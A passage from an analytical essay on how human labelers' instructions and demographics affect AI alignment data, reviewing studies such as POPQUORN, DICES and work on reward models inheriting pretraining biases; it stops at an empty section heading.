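In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of labeling. In descriptive labeling, people give their own views, as they would in a survey, while in prescriptive labeling they apply a single view set out in the guidelines. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, who all judged the same 200 Twitter posts. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement adjusted for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

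| What labelers received | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines raised agreement by about 20 points, while a short definition had no clear effect. A developer who gives labelers one sentence about harmlessness is therefore probably collecting their personal opinions. High agreement under detailed guidelines mainly shows that labelers understood the guidelines, not that they share the view they applied.

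*BeaverTails* reports a similar effect, though not from an experiment. Its first criteria for a harmful answer were too simple, and revising them increased agreement in quality checks by about 15%. The researchers also found it helpful to break their standards into a series of yes-or-no questions.

Guidelines never cover every case, and labelers use their own judgment for the rest. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse group of labelers even for prescriptive work. Descriptive work needs far more people, because a few answers can't show how opinion is distributed. Röttger and colleagues mention one study that asked 641 people about toxicity but could cover only 15 texts.

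### Misreadings, vague rules and real disagreements

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to infer why labelers disagree from their labels alone. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. They fitted simple rules to predict each person's "unsafe" labels, then compared those rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

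Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions should prevent this mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled these replies safe, but the instructions didn't settle either case.

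The researchers also found rules that differed between demographic groups. They acknowledge that disagreement caused by vague instructions is hard to separate from disagreement over values, because clarifying an instruction often means choosing someone's values. They tested the method's accuracy mostly on labels from language models, so its account of any one person's reasoning should be read with some caution. Even so, it would be worth checking whether annotators misread the instructions before attributing a gap between two countries to culture, especially if one group worked from a translation.

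Some labelers may also have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing labelers at random would also reverse some close votes, so a developer who screens for consistency should compare the results with those of random removal. But the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, so this screening can change a pool's verdicts as well as reduce its noise.

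### When to train labelers toward one standard

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers should first decide what they want from labelers. Labelers can extend the developer's own judgments to new cases, provide evidence, or have a real say as representatives of the public. The right choice depends on the question. The table below adapts some of Coyne's examples.

| Question | Whom to ask | How to treat disagreement |
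|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who can apply the company's style | Correct it against the company's answers |
| Is this medication dose right? | People with medical knowledge | Look for errors |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | A representative sample of the community | Keep it, since it is part of the answer |
| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A randomly chosen, representative group | Don't remove people for it |

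The last row is debatable. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but treats a chatbot's declining to answer as a question of democratic legitimacy. Many people would reasonably reply that a chatbot should state a well-established fact without asking the public first.

Training, worked examples and tests against a set standard suit the first two rows. In the last two, they would remove the information the developer is paying for. Coyne places InstructGPT mainly in the first category, because its researchers wrote openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On that view, the narrow screening fit the goal, but the self-assessment about cultural groups did not. Coyne also thinks that a bare request for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers leaves labelers unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own.

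A company could also screen labelers for agreement with its staff and then present their judgments as the public's. Coyne warns that the labelers would then appear to take on some of the company's responsibility for harmful outputs, although the company had kept control. A buyer or regulator told that a model reflects feedback from 60 countries should therefore ask for the screening test and the instructions as well as the list of countries.

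A developer unsure which kind of labeling it has been doing can ask labelers both of Röttger's questions about a few hundred contested items. Labelers give their own view first, before the guidelines can influence it, and then apply the guidelines. Where a person's two answers differ, the guidelines determined the label. If that happens much more often for labelers in one country, the guidelines are overriding the views the developer hired those labelers to provide.

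## Testing whether labelers' backgrounds change ratings and models

Concern about who labels alignment data usually rests on two claims: that people from different backgrounds rate the same text differently, and that models trained on different groups' ratings behave differently. Either could be true without the other. If one group rated every answer more generously than another, the difference would not affect a model trained on comparisons between answers. Two groups could also give the same average rating but prefer different answers, and models trained on their ratings would then behave differently. Researchers have tested the claim about ratings many times, since it takes only a survey. Few have tested the claim about models, which requires training at least two of them.

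### Gaps in offensiveness, politeness and safety ratings

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens present POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. Two of its four tasks asked for opinions on a scale from 1 to 5. In one, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, and in the other, 506 rated the politeness of work emails. The table shows the average gaps between groups, in points, after adjusting for the item being rated and raters' other traits.

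| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White participants | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Women minus men | −0.02 (could be chance) | −0.04 |
| Ages 60–64 minus ages 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| College degree minus high school | −0.02 (could be chance) | −0.15 |

The largest gap is about 8% of the scale's length. Men and women gave nearly the same offensiveness ratings, which surprised Pei and Jurgens because earlier work had found a gender gap in ratings of toxic language.

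Some of these gaps are less certain than the published p-values indicate. Each person rated about 50 comments, but the statistical model adjusts only for the item and not for the person, so one unusually strict participant counts as about 50 independent pieces of evidence. If a tenth of the remaining variation came from differences in how strict people are, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large. The offensiveness gap between Black and Asian participants would then fall from 4.1 standard errors to 1.7, which could easily be chance. The corresponding politeness gap would still be significant, as would the one between college and high school graduates.

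Differences in group size can also be mistaken for differences of opinion. The Reddit comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project, Ruddit. White participants' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian participants' at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens concluded that White people had probably produced the original scores. But each comment had fewer than nine ratings on average, and in a sample that matches the US population, perhaps six came from White participants and one from a Black participant. An average of six ratings is much less noisy than one rating. Given how much people disagreed overall, one rating would correlate with the old scores at about 0.42 even if Black and White participants had identical views.

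Another POPQUORN task, reading comprehension, had right answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black participants scored 0.09 lower than Asian participants, and White participants scored 0.06 lower than Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens point to unequal education and economic opportunity. If groups differ on questions like these, some of the gaps in opinion ratings may also come from how people read the text rather than from their values.

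Belonging to the group under attack may affect labelers' ratings more than their background in general. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind exercise in which 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules and 286 people judged the results. Some attacks aimed to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Black women. Members of that group usually judged those conversations, but the researchers deliberately sent some to outsiders. Members found hate speech in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be due to chance.

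The paper's text gives an overall gap of 45% to 30%, but its table has 45% to 39%, so the 30% is probably a mistake. The 39% is also odd, because the outsiders' rate was 41% for each rule separately. Only 17% of the conversations had both member and outsider judges, so the gap may simply reflect differences in how the chatbot behaved across conversations.

The judges' written reasons may be more informative than the percentages, because two groups could flag the same share of conversations but want the chatbot to change in different ways. Members of the attacked group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge something the user had said.

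The best way to find such differences is to have everyone judge the same items. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the same chatbot conversations. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They had planned for equal numbers in three age groups, but the remaining 104 raters consisted of 49 people from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

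Latino participants had the highest within-group agreement by a standard reliability measure, while White participants had the highest by two others. Which group appears more united can therefore depend on the measure used.

DICES has over 100 ratings of every conversation, which makes it good for finding conversations that people disagree about. It is weaker evidence about whole groups, since it includes only 23 Black and 25 White participants. If the share of conversations each person calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across people, chance alone would produce a gap of 8.5 points or more between two groups of that size about one time in 20. Adding conversations would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from which people happened to take part.

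### Average differences and individual labelers

A gap between group averages is a weak predictor of one person's rating. Suppose ratings of the same comment vary within each group with a standard deviation of one point. With POPQUORN's gap of 0.29, a randomly chosen Black participant would then find the comment more offensive than a randomly chosen White participant about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. But replacing an all-White pool of labelers with an all-Black one would raise the average rating by the full 0.29, and a reward model learns averages.

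The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a group's average describes its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership adds to a model that already has information about the individual. They used toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States. Their model had a separate output layer for each person, and they added another layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. For comparison, they also shuffled people among the groups at random.

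The shuffled groups worked just as well as the real ones. For women's labels, the model's F1 score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the shuffled ones. For men's labels, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. None of the differences was statistically significant for any trait. However, demographics had little room to help in this test, because the model could already learn from about 17 labels per person. They should help more with people whose labels the model hasn't seen, but *Beyond Demographics*, a later study with Llama 3 8B, found that they barely did.

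Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, cite earlier work by Alipour and colleagues in which the difficulty of a text and the sensitivity of the individual explained more of the variation than demographics did. Their own experiment gives a reason not to simulate missing labelers with models. They asked five small open models to rate texts as a person with given traits would. Agreement with human labels was usually best with at most three traits and fell when the researchers supplied all of them. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no traits at all.

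The strongest evidence that ratings are stable across groups comes from a study of personal advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 550 people dilemmas such as whether a frightened manager should admit fear to the team or hide it. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas. The method is called STAR but is unrelated to DeepMind's STAR. The researchers measured how often each group chose the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled option.

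| Share choosing the option that showed the trait | US | England | Women | Men | Ages 18–34 | Ages 45–54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 41% | 43% | 47% | 41% |
| Emotion regulation | 46% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 42% | 42% | 43% | 42% |

Men and women were never more than two points apart. The largest gap in the table was six points, between younger and middle-aged people on empathy. As a share of the scale, that is fairly close to POPQUORN's largest gaps. These results may differ more in how the researchers describe them than in the size of the gaps.

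Averages over hundreds of dilemmas can also hide disagreement about particular ones. For example, Americans might choose the empathetic option 20 percentage points more often than English people in half of the empathy dilemmas and 20 points less often in the other half. Both groups would average 42%, but models trained on their choices would give different advice. Comparing the groups on each dilemma could reveal this, but the results would be very noisy with only ten judgments per dilemma. About 93% of the judgments came from people from the United States or England, so the study provides little evidence about Bangladeshis or Kenyans.

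### Seven models, tuned on contrasting groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the same data to test whether labelers' backgrounds change ratings and whether they change models. They recruited 1,095 people online, including 563 in the United States, 525 in Germany and seven who didn't state a country. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

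All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are stupid. A small model without safety training wrote the answers. For variety, the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Participants rated 1,761 pairs of prompts and answers, drawn at random, and each pair got about three sets of ratings. The German participants read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

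Ratings differed between groups, but the published percentages are easy to misread. Ali and colleagues write that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Their regression results show that this is a difference in odds. If women agreed 40% of the time that an answer was toxic, men would agree about 35% of the time. If White participants found 40% of answers emotionally aware, Black participants would find about 49% emotionally aware. If liberals found 40% emotionally aware, conservatives would find 46% emotionally aware.

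Unlike POPQUORN's analysis, this one adjusted for the individual participant, so one strict person's ratings were less likely to be mistaken for a group difference. Seven of its 70 comparisons were significant, but three or four would normally appear significant by chance. The United States and Germany didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities. This is weak evidence about nationality in general, since the two countries are rich, Western and alike in many ways.

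The researchers then tuned models on the ratings of one group at a time. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce higher-rated answers and less likely to produce lower-rated ones, without a separate reward model. They compared liberals with conservatives and White with Black participants on emotional awareness, and women with men on toxicity. In each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers repeated the tuning on seven open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

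OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers, giving each a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and a yes or no for emotional awareness. The table gives the average results for the seven models, and the last column shows how the same groups had rated the original answers.

| Models compared | Quality scored | Difference | p-value | Ratings of the original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 | Conservatives found them more aware |
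| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 | Black participants found them more aware |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 | Women found them more toxic |

A difference of 0.049 means that about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. Tuning on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised the score by 0.083, so the gap between liberal and conservative feedback was more than half as large as the whole effect of tuning. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between female and male feedback. Ali and colleagues found larger effects from some technical choices, including how they combined conflicting ratings.

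The effects appeared only in the quality that was rated. For instance, models tuned on women's toxicity ratings were not significantly more or less emotionally aware, and models tuned on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness were not significantly more or less toxic.

### How generous ratings can produce a lower score

Conservative and Black participants rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness, yet models tuned on their feedback scored lower on it. This is possible because DPO learns from the difference between a better and a worse answer, not from how high the ratings are overall. If one person rates three answers 2, 3 and 4, and a more generous person rates them 3, 4 and 5, both rank them in the same order, so DPO would learn the same thing from each.

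The toxicity results fit the same pattern. In all three comparisons, models trained on ratings from the group that was more critical of the original answers scored better. So ratings from conservatives, Black participants and men may have changed the model's original behavior less.

One possible reason is that the scale stops at 5. If the generous person adds a point to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, they become 4, 5 and 5, and the preference for the best answer over the second best disappears from the data. Matching answers rated by different people could also blur the signal, since each participant saw only five of the 1,761 items. A mediocre answer that got a 5 from a generous rater could then rank above a better answer that got a 4 from a stricter one.

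Or the groups might judge emotional awareness differently, with GPT-4o-mini's scores closer to White liberals' judgments. A model tuned on Black participants' ratings could then have become more emotionally aware by their standard even though GPT-4o-mini scored it lower. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) offers some indirect support for this. It had 23 open models rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, using POPQUORN and a similar dataset. Without any demographic instructions, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated people. The study didn't test GPT-4o-mini, but that model is unlikely to be completely neutral.

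Telling the scorer to take another group's point of view may not fix this. Occhipinti and colleagues found that doing so tended to move ratings toward those of majority groups but away from those of minority groups. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. If the remaining errors were random, they would make the gaps look smaller than they are, but errors that depended on a style one group preferred could create or reverse a gap.

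Inconsistent labeling seems less likely to explain the racial gap. Black participants agreed with each other more than White participants did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 compared with 0.35. Like Fleiss' kappa, this measure adjusts agreement for chance. Alpha was 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, and 0.38 for both women and men. However, these figures are for toxicity ratings, while the racial and political comparisons used ratings of emotional awareness. With agreement this low, there was also no single liberal or Black view for a model to learn.

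### What the seven models can't rule out

The experiment is good evidence that changing who supplies the ratings can change a model. It is weaker evidence that the groups' backgrounds caused the change, because any two sets of people would produce somewhat different models. Ali and colleagues don't report results for participants split at random instead of by politics, race or gender.

Using seven models doesn't solve this, because all seven learned from the same liberals and conservatives. If the liberals in the sample happened to be unusually careful, all seven models would show it. The small p-values show that the gap appears in different models, but it might not appear with different people.

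The groups also rated different items. The 138 Black participants made 690 ratings of emotional awareness, covering about a third of the 1,761 items. A random set of White ratings of the same size would also cover about a third, but only about a third of those items would be ones the Black participants rated. The researchers don't mention matching the items, and if they didn't, some of the gap between the models could come from differences in the items.

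Scores on an unrelated test give an idea of how much tuned models can differ. Ali and colleagues also ran the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects such as math and history. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, scored 61.4% after tuning on White participants' ratings and 58.8% after tuning on Black participants'. The groups' different views of emotional awareness are not a plausible explanation for that gap. Two of the seven models scored about 25% even before tuning, the score expected from guessing, so they may not have been capable enough to learn a subtle preference. None of the seven was close in size to a leading commercial model, and it is unknown whether the same gaps would appear on questions about medicine or family life.

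### A better test

To find out whether, say, Bangladeshi and Filipino labelers would produce different chat models, a developer should have both groups judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. If there are too many pairs for one person to judge, the developer can divide them into batches and give each batch to equal numbers of labelers from each country. A few questions with right answers would help show whether one group is having trouble with the language or the task.

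When comparing groups of labelers, the number of people matters more than the number of judgments per person. If labelers' habits vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 2 points. With four people in each group, as with the Bangladeshis and Filipinos in the InstructGPT survey, the standard error would be about 11 points.

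The developer should then train one model on each group's judgments, with the same number of judgments per item and identical settings. Repeating this on several base models would show whether the result depends on the base model's existing biases, and repeating it with different random seeds would show how much the result varies by chance.

The most important addition is a comparison with random splits. The developer mixes all 200 people together, divides them into two groups of 100 at random, trains a model on each group and measures the gap between the models. After 19 such splits, the gap between the Bangladeshi and Filipino models should be larger than every random gap. If nationality made no difference, that would happen only one time in 20. The full test takes 40 training runs for each base model, so it makes sense to start with a small model. The developer must shuffle people rather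 than individual judgments, because shuffling judgments would spread each person's habits evenly across both groups and make the random gaps too small. Orlikowski and colleagues similarly assigned people to groups at random.

Finally, people from both countries whose judgments were not used to train the models should compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which answer. Their comparisons would separate the explanations that GPT-4o-mini's scores can't.

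| Bangladeshis prefer | Filipinos prefer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The Bangladeshi-trained model | The Filipino-trained model | The groups want different things, and training picked this up |
| The Filipino-trained model | The Filipino-trained model | The Filipino data was clearer or more consistent |
| Neither | Neither | Any difference is too small for users to notice |

The ratings are not the expensive part of such a test. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total.

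## Tracing a model's cultural leanings to their source

Only 3 of the 18 InstructGPT labelers who gave a nationality were American. Yet when researchers asked OpenAI's tuned models of that period opinion-poll questions, the answers most resembled those of liberal, well-paid American graduates. If labelers pass their outlook on to a model, you might expect its answers to reflect more Filipino or Bangladeshi views. Some of the mismatch comes from how researchers measured the models' opinions. The rest is harder to explain, because a leaning can come from the pretraining text, the prompts, the instructions or the researchers in charge, as well as from the labelers.

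### Polling a model

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by Pew Research, a US polling organization, on subjects such as guns, privacy and personal relationships. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option, then compared those probabilities with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

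Most of the options form a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", so the researchers numbered them and measured how many steps apart the two sets of answers were on average. The score for one question is:

alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next option scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and a model that always picks "not at all" scores 0. The table shows average scores for two models each from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, one base model and one tuned with human feedback.

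| US group | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base (j1-grande) | AI21 tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

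OpenAI's tuned model scored lower than the base model for every group in the table, although people often describe this result as a shift toward liberals. The scores fell least for liberals and the well paid. On most questions, the tuned model put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, whereas people in any group disagree with one another. Its approval of Joe Biden, for instance, was above 99%, which is higher than among Democrats. This is roughly what one would expect from reinforcement learning, which can turn a modest majority into near-certainty.

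Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models, and it still matched moderates best. But its score for liberals rose by 0.022 relative to its score for conservatives, compared with 0.037 for OpenAI's tuned model. Its scores by income hardly changed. Human feedback evidently doesn't shift every model equally. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 also descends from a later base model than davinci, so new pretraining data may account for some of the difference between those two.

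Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models best matched the opinions of groups that resembled the labelers in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and had degrees. They warned in a footnote that this doesn't show who was in the real labeler pool, since OpenAI hadn't published who labeled data for its commercial models. The resemblance is also inconsistent. InstructGPT's survey included no labelers aged 65 or over, and the tuned models matched that age group's opinions poorly, but so did the base models, which were trained without labelers' data. OpenAI's tuned models also matched American Muslims and Hindus relatively poorly, although 5 of the 18 labelers were Bangladeshi or Indian.

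The survey can't test the effect of the labelers' nationality, because Pew polled only people in the United States. A model whose answers always matched those of Filipinos would still come out closest to some group of Americans. So the finding doesn't really conflict with the nationality table.

### Polls from other countries

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) gave four small chat models and their base models 245 questions that pollsters had asked in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. The table shows how much closer one of the models, Llama 2, was to American answers than to those of three other countries, in percentage points of similarity.

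| Compared with | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The negative figure means that the base model was closer to Nigerian answers than to American ones. All four chat models were closer to American answers. Tuning did not clearly change how close the models were to American answers relative to German, Australian or Brazilian ones, so the models moved toward a wider group of countries than the United States alone.

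Three of the four chat models learned their preferences from GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, so their American leaning can't have come directly from human labelers at that stage. GPT-4 had learned from people, however, so human labelers could still have influenced the three models indirectly. For the fourth model, Llama 2 Chat, Meta used human labelers but hasn't reported their nationalities.

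Demonstrations may matter more than preference comparisons for some of these gaps. Ryan and colleagues also had models guess a secret word from conversations between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before tuning, accuracy hardly varied by dialect. When one developer trained the Mistral base model on demonstrations, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Preference tuning had a much smaller effect. The demonstrations were 99.9% English. The researchers found 71 Bengali examples among another model's roughly 1.3 million demonstrations. All four chat models got worse at answering Bengali questions in one of two tests, and hiring Bangladeshi labelers to rank English answers would not have fixed that.

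*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in how models judge text. Four models from the Llama and Qwen families rated online comments for hate speech, offensiveness and similar qualities, and all four diverged systematically from annotators in sub-Saharan Africa. The gap appeared in models from both an American company (Llama) and a Chinese one (Qwen), so a shared source is plausible, and the researchers suggest pretraining text. But they tested only models already tuned to follow instructions, so their results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

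### Identical labels, different reward models

The best evidence that pretraining is a source of a model's cultural leanings comes from an experiment that held the labels constant. Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with what that model has already learned. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of this remains after reward-model training.

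Researchers gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word piece in its vocabulary as an answer. Some of these researchers had previously noticed an odd contrast between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

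To test this more broadly, Christian and colleagues used a list that psychologists had compiled of words for agency (such as "success" and "ability") and communion (such as "family" and "friendship"). Over 27 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in another 27 versions that asked for the worst thing instead, which would not have happened if the models simply gave high scores to familiar words.

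The language models from which the reward models were built had the same difference, including versions that had only been pretrained. Developers usually build a reward model from a version that Meta or Google has already tuned, perhaps with help from the company's own labelers. Those labelers may have added to the difference, but it was already present after pretraining.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first, leveled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. On a second dataset, where they tried between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, overcoming the gap took roughly 100,000. Even with that many, reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models kept a large gap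 after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a technique that preserves more of the original model.

By this standard, InstructGPT's labelers supplied plenty of data, since their rankings contain at least 198,000 comparisons. But comparisons from the same ranking overlap a good deal. The 100,000 figure also comes from models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and larger reward models might need more comparisons, because the difference between the Llama and Gemma language models generally grew with their size.

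The base model can influence the chat model twice, once as its starting point and again through the reward model. In the exact solution for reinforcement learning, the starting odds of one answer over another are multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their reward scores and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the reward model gives a higher score to the answer the base model already leaned toward, training strengthens that leaning.

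Suppose two developers hire the same labelers, who have no preference between an answer that stresses freedom and one that stresses family. One developer's base model favors freedom 3 to 1, and the other's favors family 3 to 1. Perfect reward models would score the two answers equally, so the chat models would still choose freedom 75% and 25% of the time. If each reward model instead inherits its base model's leaning and scores the favored answer 0.5 higher, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.7. The chat models then choose freedom 89% and 11% of the time, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that the developers had hired labelers with opposite values.

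### Different base models, similar bias

Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models from seven base models and tested them with short statements of identity. They added "I am a woman" to the start of one copy of an answer and "I am a man" to the start of another, then recorded which copy the reward model scored higher. Since the copies were otherwise identical, an unbiased model should favor each about half the time.

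Most of the experiments used training data from Reddit advice threads, and the researchers treated the comment with more upvotes as the preferred answer. When a Llama 2 reward model trained on legal advice compared copies of the same answer, it chose the one with "I am a woman" over the one with "I am a man" about 90% of the time, and over the one with no statement about 99% of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to the worse of two different answers cut the model's accuracy from 79% to 61%.

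Before this training, the base models had different biases. For example, one favored answers from people who said they were white over answers from people who said they were Hispanic, and another did the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, they all favored "woman" among the gender statements and "black" among the racial ones. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the bias came mainly from the preference data.

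The direction of the bias depended on the dataset. Reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons favored answers that didn't state an identity, and they favored "white" over "black". The researchers point out that a chatbot had written the answers in Anthropic's data, so "I am a woman" would look out of place there. On Reddit, people who mention their identity may also tend to give more personal and popular advice. Neither result is good evidence of what the voters or labelers thought of women or Black people.

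### What might reconcile the two results

The amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement. The base models converged even though each Reddit dataset had only on the order of 10,000 examples. Christian and colleagues needed about ten times as many comparisons to overcome a gap.

A more likely explanation is how closely each test resembled the training data. Kumar and colleagues added their statements to text from the same collections they had used for training. The preference data that Christian and colleagues used consists mostly of ordinary requests and full-length answers, which provide little evidence about whether "freedom" is a better one-word reply than "love". Where the labels provide no evidence, a reward model may rely on what the base model learned.

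Ryan and colleagues found something similar at the next stage of training. They used a reward model called Starling to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, and ranked 181 countries by their scores. Across the countries covered by a 2017 Gallup poll, the ranking had a 0.93 correlation with Americans' opinions. But the chat model trained with Starling's scores didn't pick up this ranking, and its own stayed close to those of other models built on the same base. The researchers attribute this to how rarely questions about countries came up during tuning, which gave the reward model little opportunity to affect the chat model's ranking.

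The results also differ less than they first appear to. Christian and colleagues' reward models moved closer together during training, and Kumar and colleagues' models ended up biased in the same direction but to different degrees. For the gender statements in legal advice, the average departure from an even split ranged from 36 to 48 percentage points, depending on the base model. Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have left more of the original model intact.

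Researchers could test whether relevance is what matters by writing a few thousand comparisons about freedom and family, adding them to the shared training data and repeating the Llama–Gemma experiment. If it is, the gap should close with far fewer than 100,000 comparisons. A control run with the same number of extra comparisons about another subject, such as cooking, would show whether the subject made the difference.

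### How much training data concerns culture

If labelers mainly influence the subjects they see, it matters how often those subjects involve culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million examples from public datasets for references to customs, values, food, holidays and other cultural content.

| Dataset | Stage of training | Share tagged as cultural |
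|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Demonstrations | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference comparisons | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Demonstrations of reasoning | 0.8% |

The paper describes a steady decline from one stage to the next, but its totals rise between demonstrations and preference comparisons. The comparison between pretraining and later stages is also rough. The researchers sampled 100,000 English documents and up to 10,000 from each of the other languages, which gives small languages far more weight than they have in real pretraining. For later stages, they tagged only the prompts, assuming that a good answer to a cultural question will be cultural too. The tags also matched human judgments only loosely. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a drop from 65% to 12%.

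Subject matter explains much of the drop. Mathematics made up about 42% of the tagged examples in Dolci Instruct, and only 3% of those had cultural content. A labeler comparing proofs has no opportunity to affect what a model says about weddings, wherever that labeler grew up. By contrast, 68% of the prompts that volunteers around the world wrote for the Aya dataset were cultural, so who writes the prompts and what they write about can make a large difference.

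It is less clear that a scarcity of cultural examples causes models' cultural mistakes. Sahu and colleagues further trained a small multilingual model on only the cultural part of a set of demonstrations. Its score rose by just 0.2 points on a test of social norms and fell by 0.8 on a test of everyday cultural knowledge. In a second experiment, they kept all the demonstrations and tagged them by culture, subject, place and other features. That raised the social-norms score by 8 points compared with untagged training, but the knowledge score still fell by 1 point. Adding more cultural examples may help less than making their context clear.

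### Instructions and researchers

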